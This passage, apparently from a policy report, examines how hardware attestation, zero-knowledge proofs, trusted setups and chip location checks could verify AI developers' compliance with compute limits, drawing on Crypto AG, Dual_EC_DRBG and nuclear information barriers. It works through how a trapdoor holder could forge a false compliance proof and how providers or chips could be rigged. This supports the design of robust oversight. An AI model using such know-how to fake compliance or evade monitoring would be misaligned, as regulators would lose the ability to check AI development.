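Now suppose the developer encodes its records as the polynomial f(x) = x² + 1, where f(3) is the compute it used. The true value is 10 and the limit is 5, so the developer has broken the rule. It has to publish f(t)G. It can do this without knowing t by adding 25G and G to get 26G. This commits the developer to the records without revealing them.

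To prove honestly that f(3) = 10, the developer divides f(x) − 10 by x − 3. The result is exactly x + 3, and the division comes out exactly only if the claimed value is correct. The developer publishes (t + 3)G, or 8G, as its proof. The verifier then checks that

f(t) − 10 = (t + 3)(t − 3),

which in this example is 26 − 10 = 8 × 2. The verifier sees only points and does not know the numbers behind them, but an operation called a pairing makes it possible to check the equation anyway.

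Suppose the developer wants to claim that f(3) = 4, which would be within the limit. Dividing x² − 3 by x − 3 leaves a remainder of 6, so a developer who doesn't know t has no valid proof to publish. But someone who knows that t = 5 only needs a number w for which 26 − 4 = w × 2. That number is 11, so they publish 11G and the verifier accepts the false claim.

The hidden number t connects G and 5G here, just as d connects P and Q in Dual_EC_DRBG. In both cases the published points look the same whether their maker destroyed the secret or kept it, and one secret works against everyone who uses those points. In 2007 NIST said it had no evidence that anyone held the trapdoor value, and the same statement about t would be just as unhelpful.

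The trusted setup is harder to fix than Dual_EC_DRBG. The NSA could have hashed a published phrase to get Q, so that nobody would know d. That does not work for this kind of proof system, because 5G and 25G must follow a pattern that depends on t, and hashing would produce unrelated points. Either somebody has to know t for a while, or several people have to generate the points together in a ceremony so that none of them knows it.

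The holder of d can read other people's encrypted connections, while the holder of t can make a violation look like compliance. The holder of t does not normally learn anything about the developer's data, provided the published points follow the correct pattern.

### Leaked secrets and false certificates

The fear that an oversight system might leak a developer's secrets has strong historical support. Customers of Crypto AG lost the information they had bought its machines to protect, and Juniper's altered software exposed its customers to the same loss. An AI developer could lose its secrets in a similar way if it sent a model to a computer that falsely attested to being a protected testing environment. In 2025 academic researchers demonstrated hardware attacks that undermined attestation on widely used processors.

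None of the historical cases shows an agency using a compromised provider to falsely certify that the agency was following a rule. The cases can still indirectly support the concern about false certificates, if the same kind of access would have made forgery possible and someone had a reason to use it that way.

The technical part of the argument is strong. An eavesdropper who knew the trapdoor value for Dual_EC_DRBG could sometimes calculate a web server's long-term signing key and impersonate the server. If a chip used predictable random numbers to sign its receipts, someone could obtain its key in much the same way and sign any number they liked. Predictable random numbers would also undermine the rechecking of training steps, because a developer who knew which steps the protected computer would repeat could falsify the rest. Agencies have even built a counterfeit device that passed for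 the genuine one, the special Aroflex for Turkey.

Official testing might not have caught any of this, since laboratories certified both ScreenOS and a version of OpenSSL even though their random number generators did not work as intended. Those faults were apparently accidental, and a deliberately hidden fault would presumably be harder to find.

The historical cases are less informative about motive. The CIA and the BND wanted to read other governments' messages, and they didn't have to lie to an inspector about their own conduct to do so. A false certificate mainly benefits the developer under inspection or its government, so the saboteur would have to control a provider that its own inspector relied on. An American company would probably find it hard to corrupt its chip supplier to deceive an American regulator, although it might be able to influence an auditor it was paying.

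The motive would be stronger between rival states. If China accepted attestations from American chips as evidence of what American data centres were doing, the US government might want to be able to produce false ones for military reasons, and it would have jurisdiction over the chips' designer. China would have an equivalent motive if the United States relied on attestations from Chinese chips.

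A false certificate would also be harder to hide than eavesdropping. Someone who reads intercepted messages doesn't have to do anything the victim can observe. A forbidden training run requires thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and many employees, and it produces a model that somebody presumably wants to use. But a false certificate might only have to be believed for the months a training run takes, whereas Crypto AG had to keep its customers' trust for decades.

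The cases make it reasonable to worry about false certificates, but they are better evidence of how someone could produce one than of whether anyone would want to or would succeed. The risk still matters, because a regulator who believes a false certificate may stop looking for other evidence and could end up worse off than one with no certificate.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Auditors of AI companies are security providers too, because regulators and the public rely on the auditors' judgements without being able to reproduce them. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose AI models on its behalf. In September, Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised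 to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that six companies had signed a White House accord that included an external auditor for each, but the accord is voluntary.

An embedded evaluator can notice things that receipts would not show, such as employees preparing a much larger training run than the company has reported. Crypto AG's history suggests that honest insiders can be useful even when management is compromised, since engineers such as Mengia Caflisch kept finding weaknesses in its ciphers. But their managers decided which repairs reached customers, and an evaluator who can report only to the company could face the same problem.

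Professional reputation is not much protection either, since Kjell-Ove Widman's reputation helped him reassure Crypto AG's customers. An evaluator secretly working for a foreign government could learn a developer's plans, and one loyal to the developer could overlook a violation. Evaluators also have an ordinary commercial reason not to be too strict if the developer chooses and pays them.

Auditors can also make technical checks more reliable. In the worked example, only the auditor's count of the chips guards against undeclared ones. The receipts limit what a dishonest auditor can misreport, because a false report would have to agree with signed records from thousands of chips.

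### Controlled disclosure and access built into chips

One group of proponents starts from structured transparency, meaning controlled information flows that answer a particular question without exposing everything else. An airport sniffer dog, for example, can check for explosives without anyone having to open every suitcase. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), by Andrew Trask and co-authors, develops the idea. It distinguishes keeping information private from verifying that it is genuine, which corresponds fairly well to the difference between preventing leaks and preventing false certificates.

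The case for structured transparency depends on the alternative. A regulator that held full copies of every important model would be an attractive target for spies, and developers would resist handing over the copies. A structured transparency system that might have a hidden weakness could still be safer than that arrangement. If the realistic alternative is no oversight at all, the comparison depends more on how likely a false certificate is and how much people would rely on it.

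Testing a finished model cannot replace a check on its training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that red-team evaluations, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, cover only known threats. They also cannot show whether a company followed an agreed training procedure. Examining a model does not reliably show how much compute was used to train it, so checking compliance with a compute limit requires some evidence about the training process.

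Supporters of chip-based verification want that evidence to come from the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* argues that signed certificates could be especially valuable where trust is low, such as between commercial or geopolitical competitors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a separate "guarantee processor" that would encrypt and authenticate the AI chip's data. The processor would erase its secrets if someone tried to break into it, and might permanently blow its own fuses. Such a device could record the amount of compute used, hashes of the training data and the conditions under which a model runs.

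The protection against tampering would also obstruct an honest outsider who wanted to find out whether the processor contained a backdoor. The developer would have to trust a sealed device in its own data centre, much as embassies trusted their cipher machines.

Critics object that a control built into a chip can also give someone else access to it. For example, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* includes a licensing scheme in which a regulator periodically renews a chip's certificate, and the chip slows down or stops if the certificate expires. Whoever controls the renewals could shut down a customer's chips. This danger differs from a leak or a false certificate, and a customer abroad might fear it more.

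### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

China made a similar accusation in 2025 about the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US restrictions on exports to China. On 31 July, about two weeks after the Trump administration had allowed sales to resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged vulnerabilities and backdoors. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator mentioned US lawmakers' calls for tracking features and said that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies as mature. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the experts were unnamed and that Nvidia denied having any backdoor that would let someone access or control its chips remotely.

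The Chinese regulator did not publish technical evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor. Its statement combined two claims, that a company could build a tracking system and that it had hidden one in a product it already sold, and the first may be true without the second. China may also have had commercial or diplomatic reasons for making the accusation. But within days Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, confirmed that US officials were discussing software or physical changes to chips for better location tracking (Taipei Times, 2025).

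Nvidia replied at greater length in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argued that a secret backdoor is always a vulnerability, that a built-in kill switch would help hackers, and that the Clipper chip had shown the danger of giving governments special access. It contrasted such controls with software that customers knowingly choose to use.

The Clipper chip is only a partial precedent. Its key escrow was public, so we can learn little from it about what a secret backdoor in the H20 would look like. Matt Blaze's discovery that users could disable the escrow may be more relevant to chip-based oversight, because a developer might disable a built-in control too.

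Nvidia's denial also could not prove to a Chinese customer that the chips had no backdoor, because a company with a backdoor would deny it too, as Crypto AG's management did in the 1990s. Chinese authorities discouraged firms from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). A government can act on an unconfirmed suspicion of a backdoor, so a chip-based oversight agreement could fail even if the chips have none.

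### US bills on chip location

The lawmakers' proposal was the Chip Security Act, which members of both US parties introduced in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. The bill concerns where chips are, not how developers use them, but one way to check a chip's location relies on the same attestation keys as the compute check.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the method using a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A trusted "landmark server" at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip answers with its authenticated identity. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in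 Kuala Lumpur.

The speed of light sets the distance limit, and no manufacturer can weaken it. But the inspector still has to trust that the answer came from the right chip. If someone copied the chip's secret key to another device near the landmark server, that device could answer while the real chip was in China, and the inspector would have a false certificate of location.

In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a version of the bill that did not require location-tracking technology or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In June, one of the bill's sponsors, Bill Huizenga, offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" within a year of the amendment becoming law.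 The mechanism could be a periodic inspection, an attestation by a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, or a location check through a landmark server.

The amendment states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch, a mechanism that restricts where a chip works, or anything that would meaningfully undermine the chip's cybersecurity. Nor does it direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. This answers part of the criticism, but a foreign buyer might still note that the amendment does not prohibit such features, that it preserves the government's other enforcement powers, and that the Secretary could later require "enhanced" mechanisms. Officials would have to assess whether those mechanisms could introduce new vulnerabilities.

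The industry has disagreed about whether tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, another sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". His account appears in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says prototypes already work on H100 chips and objects that critics want the technology proven at global scale before anyone may deploy it.

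Nvidia has since moved closer to what the bill would require. In early November 2026 its Fleet Intelligence service was still mostly voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive every customer's location data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require the service for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. Unlike Crypto AG's customers, Nvidia's customers know about the monitoring, but the service is no longer the purely optional software that Nvidia defended in 2025.

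The same announcement included a new national security team that would deal with American intelligence and security agencies. A company under scrutiny over smuggling has ordinary reasons to have such a team, but a foreign government that already suspected a backdoor would probably find the team less reassuring.

By November, the Senate's defence bill included the Chip Security Act, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* cites unnamed sources as saying that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to keep the act in the final package with minimal changes. The act was therefore likely to become law, but Congress had not yet published the final text or passed the package.

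Huizenga's version would not apply to chips inside the United States, so it would not help a regulator check an American developer's data centres there. A separate export rule is closer to the compute check. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), since 19 November 2026 the US has required a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that provides more than a certain amount of remote computing power to companies headquartered in China. To enforce the rule, officials need to know how much computing power a data centre provides, and to whom. The data centre's other customers will not want it to reveal more than that.

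### Where the comparison with Crypto AG breaks down

Crypto AG's customers dealt with the company separately, and those that found a flaw had reason to keep quiet about it. Rival states that negotiated an AI agreement would know from the start that each might cheat. They could choose chips at random, examine them together and refuse any device that neither side could inspect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also describes schemes in which a large training run can start only if all the parties approve it with cryptographic signatures.

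Joint inspection would work best against a weakness that one side had planted, because the other side would want to expose it. It would work less well if a state discovered a flaw that allowed it to cheat, because that state might stay silent, as the Argentine navy wanted Crypto AG to do about the HC-500. An AI developer could also stay silent about weaknesses in cryptography that its own models found.

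Mathematical proofs also reduce the need to trust a vendor. The regulator can write its own verification program, or have several people each write one independently, and reject any proof that fails. If the proof system is sound, the developer's hardware and software should not be able to produce a valid proof of a false statement, even if they are completely untrustworthy.

This protection covers only the statement in the proof. A proof that a set of receipts adds up to less than 10^26 operations doesn't show whether the chips counted correctly or whether other chips were running elsewhere. The verification program could also contain a mistake like the shared counter in ScreenOS, and the system's parameters might come from a setup whose secret somebody kept. A proof that relies on random challenges is unsafe if the developer can predict them, so even a regulator who doesn't trust any chip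 maker needs a good random number generator.

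## Technical designs that reduce reliance on one provider

A regulator choosing that random number generator would want to know that nobody had rigged its constants. The designer can partly reassure the regulator by deriving them from a public source, such as the digits of pi, with a published procedure that anyone can repeat. How much reassurance this should give depends on what the designer might be hiding.

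Generating the point Q by hashing a phrase would have worked well against the Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor. The NSA could have tried a billion phrases without learning the trapdoor value for any of the resulting points, because each would have required solving a separate discrete logarithm problem. The method is less effective against a saboteur who can recognise a rare weakness in the result, because they can try many phrases and choose one that produces it.

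### Constants that seem to be explained

In *How to manipulate curve standards*, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015) tested how far such a saboteur could get. The paper is a satire addressed to "Jerry", who knows a secret attack on a small fraction of elliptic curves and wants a standards body to adopt one of them. Bernstein and his colleagues had no such attack, so as a harmless stand-in they looked for curves with a coefficient that starts with the hexadecimal digits BADA55EC, a pattern found in about one number in 4.3 billion.

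Some users accept standard curves without any explanation of where they came from. China in 2010 and France in 2011 published curves without saying how they had chosen them. A malicious designer can exploit this by generating curves until one with a secret weakness passes the public security tests. In one demonstration, a single processor core took 78 minutes to find a curve that passed the tests and had a conspicuously repetitive coefficient.

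More careful users expect the curve to come from hashing a published seed. A dishonest curve designer cannot work backwards from a curve to a seed, but he can try seeds until he likes the result and then claim that it was his first attempt. "How to manipulate curve standards" reports a search that used 41 graphics cards, each trying 170 million seeds a second, and found a BADA55 curve of the same size as P-256 within seven hours. The cards could have tried up to 180 trillion seeds in that time, of which about 41,000 would have given the required first digits. The NSA chose the seeds for NIST's curves and could have searched in the same way, although it could have tried far fewer seeds with 1990s computers.

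Brainpool, a German-led group, derived the seeds for its curves from well-known mathematical constants. A saboteur could still choose which constant to use and how to turn it into a curve. Choosing from 17 constants and their reciprocals, 10 hash functions, 10 ways of writing a number in binary and 10 ways of using the hash gives 34,000 possible curves, each with a reasonable explanation. Bernstein and colleagues found that plausible variations of Brainpool's procedure produce millions. If one curve in a million is weak, a saboteur with a million curves to choose from has about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one weak curve.

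Explaining the constants still prevents a saboteur from choosing curves with rarer weaknesses, and nobody outside the agencies knows whether an attack like Jerry's exists. According to a 2014 NIST presentation quoted in the paper, no sufficiently large classes of weak curves were known. A standards body can limit the choice further by fixing the whole procedure in advance and then using as input a number nobody can control, such as the result of a future lottery draw. A saboteur would then have to rig the lottery or find an excuse to repeat the procedure.

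### Setup ceremonies

Some proof systems need public points that follow a pattern based on a secret number t, so hashing a phrase cannot generate them. Several people can instead generate the points in a ceremony. Each participant takes the previous participant's two points, multiplies the first by a secret number and the second by the square of that number, and publishes the results with a proof that they did this correctly.

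Suppose three participants choose the secrets 2, 3 and 4. The first publishes 2G and 4G, the second turns these into 6G and 36G, and the third turns those into 24G and 576G. The final t is 24, and calculating it from the secrets requires all three. If one participant destroys their secret, the other two would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem to find t.

A regulator that takes part in the ceremony needs to trust only itself, and rival governments can join on the same terms. The ceremony that the Ethereum blockchain completed in 2023 received more than 140,000 contributions. A similar procedure could have produced Q for Dual_EC_DRBG, with the NSA as one of several participants.

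If everyone in the ceremony uses the same software and its random number generator is predictable, somebody could work out every secret, including those of honest participants. The ceremony's design may also be wrong. In 2018 the developers of the cryptocurrency Zcash discovered that the public record of their 2016 ceremony contained extra values that would have let people forge coins, even if all six participants were honest. A regulator can avoid ceremonies by choosing a proof system whose parameters come from a hash function, but its proofs are usually larger.

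### Open competitions

Well-explained constants do not help if the algorithm is weak in some other way. In 1997, NIST invited cryptographers around the world to submit designs for a successor to the Data Encryption Standard and to attack one another's submissions. It accepted 15 candidates, narrowed them to five, and in 2000 chose a cipher by two Belgians, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

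People who enter an open competition have a reason to publish flaws in rival designs, whereas governments that found flaws in Crypto AG's machines had reasons to keep quiet. Dual_EC_DRBG would probably have lost such a competition because it was slow and biased, and competitors would have asked where Q came from. The designers of GEA-1 and TEA1 would have had to publish their algorithms to enter.

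FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks* recounts that NIST chose its first post-quantum algorithms, designed to withstand quantum computers, in 2022 after a six-year competition. Outsiders broke some candidates very late. Early that year, a researcher broke the smallest version of Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, with an attack that ran in one weekend on a laptop. That summer, another attack broke SIKE, which NIST was still considering as a backup for key exchange, in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST had standardised neither, so the process worked, but experts had studied both for years without finding these weaknesses.

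Reviewers can also run out of time. In the satirical slides *Standardization for the black hat*, Bernstein notes that NIST's competition for a new hash function, SHA-3, occupied 200 cryptographers for years. During the same period, NIST published about a dozen other cryptographic documents. Reviewers caught a severe flaw in one encryption method, EAX Prime, just before NIST standardised it, but took years to find an error in the security proof of another. Bernstein jokes that saboteurs overloaded the reviewers on purpose. There is no evidence of this, but a saboteur could benefit from the overload without having caused it.

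The organiser can also change the winning design after the competition. In 2013 NIST proposed lowering some of SHA-3's security levels to make it faster, but dropped the idea after cryptographers objected.

### Combining components

Even a well-reviewed algorithm may fail, so designers can combine two so that an attacker has to defeat both. Suppose one random number generator produces 1011 and another produces 0110. Adding them bit by bit, without carrying, gives 1101. An attacker who can predict only the second generator still cannot predict the sum, so combining Dual_EC_DRBG with a sound generator would have made it harmless.

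However, the generators must work independently. If a rigged generator can read the other's 1011 before producing its own output, it can also output 1011 and make the sum 0000. The software must also run both generators. ScreenOS was supposed to pass its random numbers through a second generator, but a bug skipped this step and left users with Dual_EC_DRBG alone.

Web browsers already combine two methods of agreeing on a key. Firefox prefers a hybrid called X25519MLKEM768, according to Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*. The hybrid runs X25519, an older elliptic-curve method, alongside ML-KEM, the post-quantum method that NIST standardised in 2024. Each method produces a secret, and the browser and server derive the session's keys from both secrets. Cloudflare (2026), which handles connections for many websites, reported in April that post-quantum cryptography protected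 more than two-thirds of the web traffic it received from human users.

In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real connections, but always together with an older method, X25519. When researchers broke SIKE three years later, anyone who had recorded those connections still could not read them without also breaking X25519.

### The dispute over pure ML-KEM

Since 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has argued over whether to publish a specification for using ML-KEM alone in TLS. The hybrid version, which combines ML-KEM with a second method, has advanced more easily and is on the standards track as RFC 10024 (Kwiatkowski et al., 2026). According to the IESG, the group that approves IETF documents, the main controversy over that version was which hybrids to recommend.

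*NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* (Lee, 2026) argues that the hybrid adds only 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of computing. The disputed specification, *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026), lists the main ML-KEM values as 1,184 bytes in one direction and 1,088 in the other, so including the older method makes them about 3 per cent longer. Bernstein considers it frivolous to take the security risk of omitting a second layer that adds so little.

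Supporters reply that the specification does not tell anyone to use pure ML-KEM. Dukhovni (2026), replying to Lee, says it gives people who have chosen that option a stable description of it. Several mobile and Wi-Fi standards bodies wanted such a reference. Ivezic (2026), in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, adds that software running one method is simpler than software running two.

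According to LWN, some of the demand for a pure option comes from the NSA's requirements for products that the US government buys. These call for ML-KEM-1024, the strongest version, at every classification level, and the NSA does not require a second method alongside it. Williams (2025), in *NSA up to their old tricks*, argues that how much the pure version is used today matters little, because government contracts can force vendors to adopt it. NIST's certification rule similarly pushed companies towards the default points for Dual_EC_DRBG.

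The designs are less alike. ML-KEM came out of an open competition, and software generates a new public table of numbers for every key, so there is no fixed Q for a saboteur to choose. Ivezic notes that none of the objectors claims ML-KEM is broken. They worry about an undiscovered flaw, which would expose every recorded connection that used pure ML-KEM.

Dual_EC_DRBG came up directly when Jacob Appelbaum, one of the objectors, pointed out that ML-KEM reveals raw output from one side's random number generator to the other. ML-KEM's original designers hashed this output first, but NIST removed the step because its standard already requires an approved generator. Someone replied in the thread that the problem is not specific to pure ML-KEM, since TLS reveals random numbers anyway. The specification now warns about the danger and cites the 2014 study of attacks on Dual_EC_DRBG in TLS.

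The working group needed three rounds of final comments. The first ended in December 2025 without consensus, and Bernstein counted 22 objectors in the February 2026 round. He appealed repeatedly, including with a *Complaint to IESG regarding a declaration of consensus* in January. In July the chairs declared "rough consensus", saying that about seven in ten established participants and recognised experts were in favour. When a European Commission official asked how they had weighed the responses, the chairs declined to release further analysis. By October the specification was awaiting publication as an informational document. The IETF's registry marks pure ML-KEM "N" under "Recommended", which means the IETF has made no statement about its suitability.

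The objectors have the better security argument, because the second method adds little overhead and nobody can rule out a flaw in ML-KEM. Publishing an unrecommended option does limited harm as long as buyers notice its "N" label, though a purchasing rule could make it common anyway.

### What the discoveries of late 2026 changed

On 30 November 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack, found by one of its Claude models, on the type of mathematics behind ML-KEM. A panel of 21 independent cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded that the attack fell far short of breaking ML-KEM as used today, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* reports that even 2^1000 quantum operations would not be nearly enough to break the smallest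 version.

Two days later, US agencies said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, and did not name the algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects what outsiders have pieced together. Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was broken in the cryptographers' technical sense. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, infers from the NSA's guidance that ordinary computers may be able to attack common 256-bit curves. As of 4 December, nobody had confirmed either claim.

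Both parts of the usual hybrid, X25519 and ML-KEM, therefore came under some doubt within a week. If the reports about elliptic curves are right and extend to X25519, the hybrid is as strong as ML-KEM alone, but no stronger, against anyone who has the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that the review group encouraged hybrids that combine "different mathematical foundations" and asked NIST to standardise more varied designs.

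A practical attack on P-256 could reveal the trapdoor value for Dual_EC_DRBG's standard points. If the attack also worked on the curves used in proof systems, it could reveal the secret number from a trusted setup, even if every participant had destroyed their share.

The NSA's advice that week directed organisations to the hybrid methods in RFC 10024, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. This is evidence against the suspicion that the agency wants to keep hybrids out of general use. One of the three hybrids includes ML-KEM-1024, the algorithm the NSA requires, so a product could use it alongside a second algorithm.

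### Three providers and common control

Combining providers helps only if the same adversary does not control all of them. Suppose a regulator has three providers check the same claim, and a false claim gets through only if all three are compromised. If each independently has a 10 per cent chance of being compromised, there is a 0.1 per cent chance (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) that all three are.

If there is also a 5 per cent chance that one agency secretly controls all three providers, and they are otherwise independent, the total probability is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.051, which is about 51 times as high as before.

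| Number of providers | Chance that all are compromised, if independent | The same, with a 5% chance of common control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.145 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.051 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.050 |

Adding providers beyond the second does little to reduce the risk. Halving the chance of common control would reduce the risk with three providers to about 0.026, so a regulator should put more effort into investigating who controls the providers than into finding a fourth.

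The figure of 5 per cent would have been far too optimistic for a government buying cipher machines around 1980, since more than a dozen of Crypto AG's rivals were under some degree of Western control. If the government had encrypted each message on a Crypto AG machine and again on one from Siemens, Western agencies might still have read it. A second machine from Gretag would have protected the messages much better, because the agencies did not control Gretag at the time and the NSA could read few of the messages from Gretag's new machines.

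Requiring all the providers to agree also lets any one of them block an honest claim. With three independent providers, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one is compromised. If the regulator instead accepts the verdict of any two, the chance that compromised providers can block an honest claim falls to 2.8 per cent. The chance that they can get a false claim accepted is also 2.8 per cent, which is 28 times as high as under unanimity.

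AI chips from different companies may be less independent than they appear. Nvidia and AMD both design chips in the United States, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of their advanced ones. One government could pressure both designers, and one saboteur at TSMC could affect both companies' chips. Providers in rival countries are less likely to cooperate secretly, so a check that needs approval from both an American and a Chinese device may be safer than one that uses three American devices.

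### Reproducible builds and public logs

Inspecting a product's source code proves little unless the manufacturer built the product from that code. Reproducible builds let users check this. Developers remove anything that makes two compilations differ, such as timestamps, so that everyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical program. A user can then compile the source and compare the result's hash with that of the manufacturer's copy.

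This would expose an intruder who tampers with a program while the company is compiling it, as happened to SolarWinds in 2020. It would not by itself have protected Juniper's customers, because the intruder changed the source code, and compiling it again would have reproduced the altered Q. If the source had been public, outsiders could at least have seen the change, though Debian's faulty random number generator went unnoticed for almost two years in public source code.

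A rigged compiler can also insert the same backdoor into every copy of a program. Checkers can look for this by rebuilding the compiler with a second, independently written compiler.

Reproducible builds also don't show whether all customers get the same program. Crypto AG could sell machines of different strengths in the same case by changing a few memory chips. With a public log, a manufacturer records the hash of every release, and devices install only listed releases. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash is left. Changing an old entry would change that final hash. In a log of a million releases, a device needs only about 20 hashes to check that its release is included.

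Browsers already rely on similar logs for the certificates that identify websites. Mozilla says these logs make it hard to misuse a signing key undetected. A dishonest operator could show one customer a different version of the log, so customers or independent witnesses need to compare the final numbers. Somebody also has to examine what the log records. Juniper, for example, would have logged its altered releases like any others, because it believed they were genuine.

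A regulator could use such a log as the list of approved software for attestation. Apple has done something similar since 2024 for servers that run its AI models. An iPhone sends a request only to servers that attest to running software listed in a public log, which researchers can inspect. This guards against a secret version for one customer, but the user must still trust the chip that signs the attestation.

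### Inspecting hardware

A customer can buy a chip, remove its layers one by one and photograph the circuits under a microscope. If the designer supplies the plans, the customer can check that the factory followed them. But removing the layers destroys the chip, so the customer cannot use the one they checked.

Some changes to a chip are also very hard to see. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed how a factory could weaken a random number generator designed by Intel by changing only the chemical treatment of a few transistors. The wiring would look the same, and the generator would still pass its built-in test. Other researchers later detected such changes with an electron microscope, but this takes much more work.

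Inspectors also cannot tell that a design is weak unless they understand the weakness. The Swiss police examined Crypto AG's machines and found no evidence of rigging, even though those machines had far fewer parts than an AI chip.

### How nuclear inspectors share equipment

Nuclear arms control has a similar problem, because two rivals must trust the same equipment. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead before the host country dismantles it. The host country cannot allow a full radiation measurement, because that would reveal how the warhead works.

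The proposed solution is an information barrier, a sealed measuring device that shows only a pass or a fail. It might check whether the object contains more than a certain mass of weapons-grade plutonium. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway began developing one together in 2007. The host must be sure that the device does not leak the measurement, and the inspector must be sure that it does not show a pass for a fake warhead. AI developers and regulators would have the same two fears, leaked secrets and false certificates.

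Joint design deals with part of the problem, because both sides agree on every component, keep the device as simple as possible and study the complete plans. But one side may secretly alter a unit after building it, and the inspector usually cannot take a used unit home to examine it, because it might still hold secret data.

The inspector therefore chooses at random which units to use and which to take apart. Suppose the host builds ten supposedly identical units and rigs one. The inspector picks one for the measurement and five others to dismantle. The rigged unit has a 10 per cent chance of being used, a 50 per cent chance of being dismantled, and a 40 per cent chance of being neither.

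Rigging more units does not help the host. With two rigged units, the host succeeds only if the inspector picks one for use and does not dismantle the other, and the chance of this is 8.9 per cent. With three, it falls to 5 per cent. If the host rigs all ten, the inspector is certain to dismantle a rigged one. These figures assume that the inspector can recognise a rigged unit by taking it apart, which is a good reason to keep the device simple.

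In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton built an unusually simple prototype information barrier around the 6502, a 1970s processor with about 3,500 transistors. Inspectors can examine every part of such a chip, and the old ones date from long before anyone could have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection with them. The method has worked in demonstrations, but no arms control treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to confirm a warhead, so it remains untested against a determined cheat.

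### What would carry over to AI chips

Random selection would work well for AI chips. If a developer has altered 2 per cent of the 20,000 chips in a data centre, an inspector who dismantles 150 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip. Inspectors could also compare the data centre's chips with ones bought on the open market, which would make it risky for a manufacturer to supply a special version to one customer, as the NSA and Philips did with Turkey's Aroflex machines.

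Sampling does not help against a weakness that the manufacturer deliberately put into every chip, because the inspector may not recognise it. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, more than 20 million times as many as the 6502, and Nvidia would not want to show foreign inspectors the complete plans. Rival states could not easily design a replacement together, because each treats its chip technology as a strategic advantage.

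A warhead measurement may take minutes or hours, with both sides watching a device whose program never changes. An AI chip, by contrast, runs for years in the developer's building and needs regular software updates, so the developer would have much more time to tamper with it, and each update would need a new check.

A more practical design would leave the AI chips uninspected and have both sides build a small separate device to monitor them. The device could measure the power that a group of chips uses, or record hashes of the data passing between them for inspectors to check later. It could use old, simple components and show the inspector only whether the developer had kept to the agreed limit. But the device could monitor only the cables connected to it, so inspectors would still have to make sure that the developer had not installed other cables that bypass it.

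## Institutional checks on security providers and standards bodies

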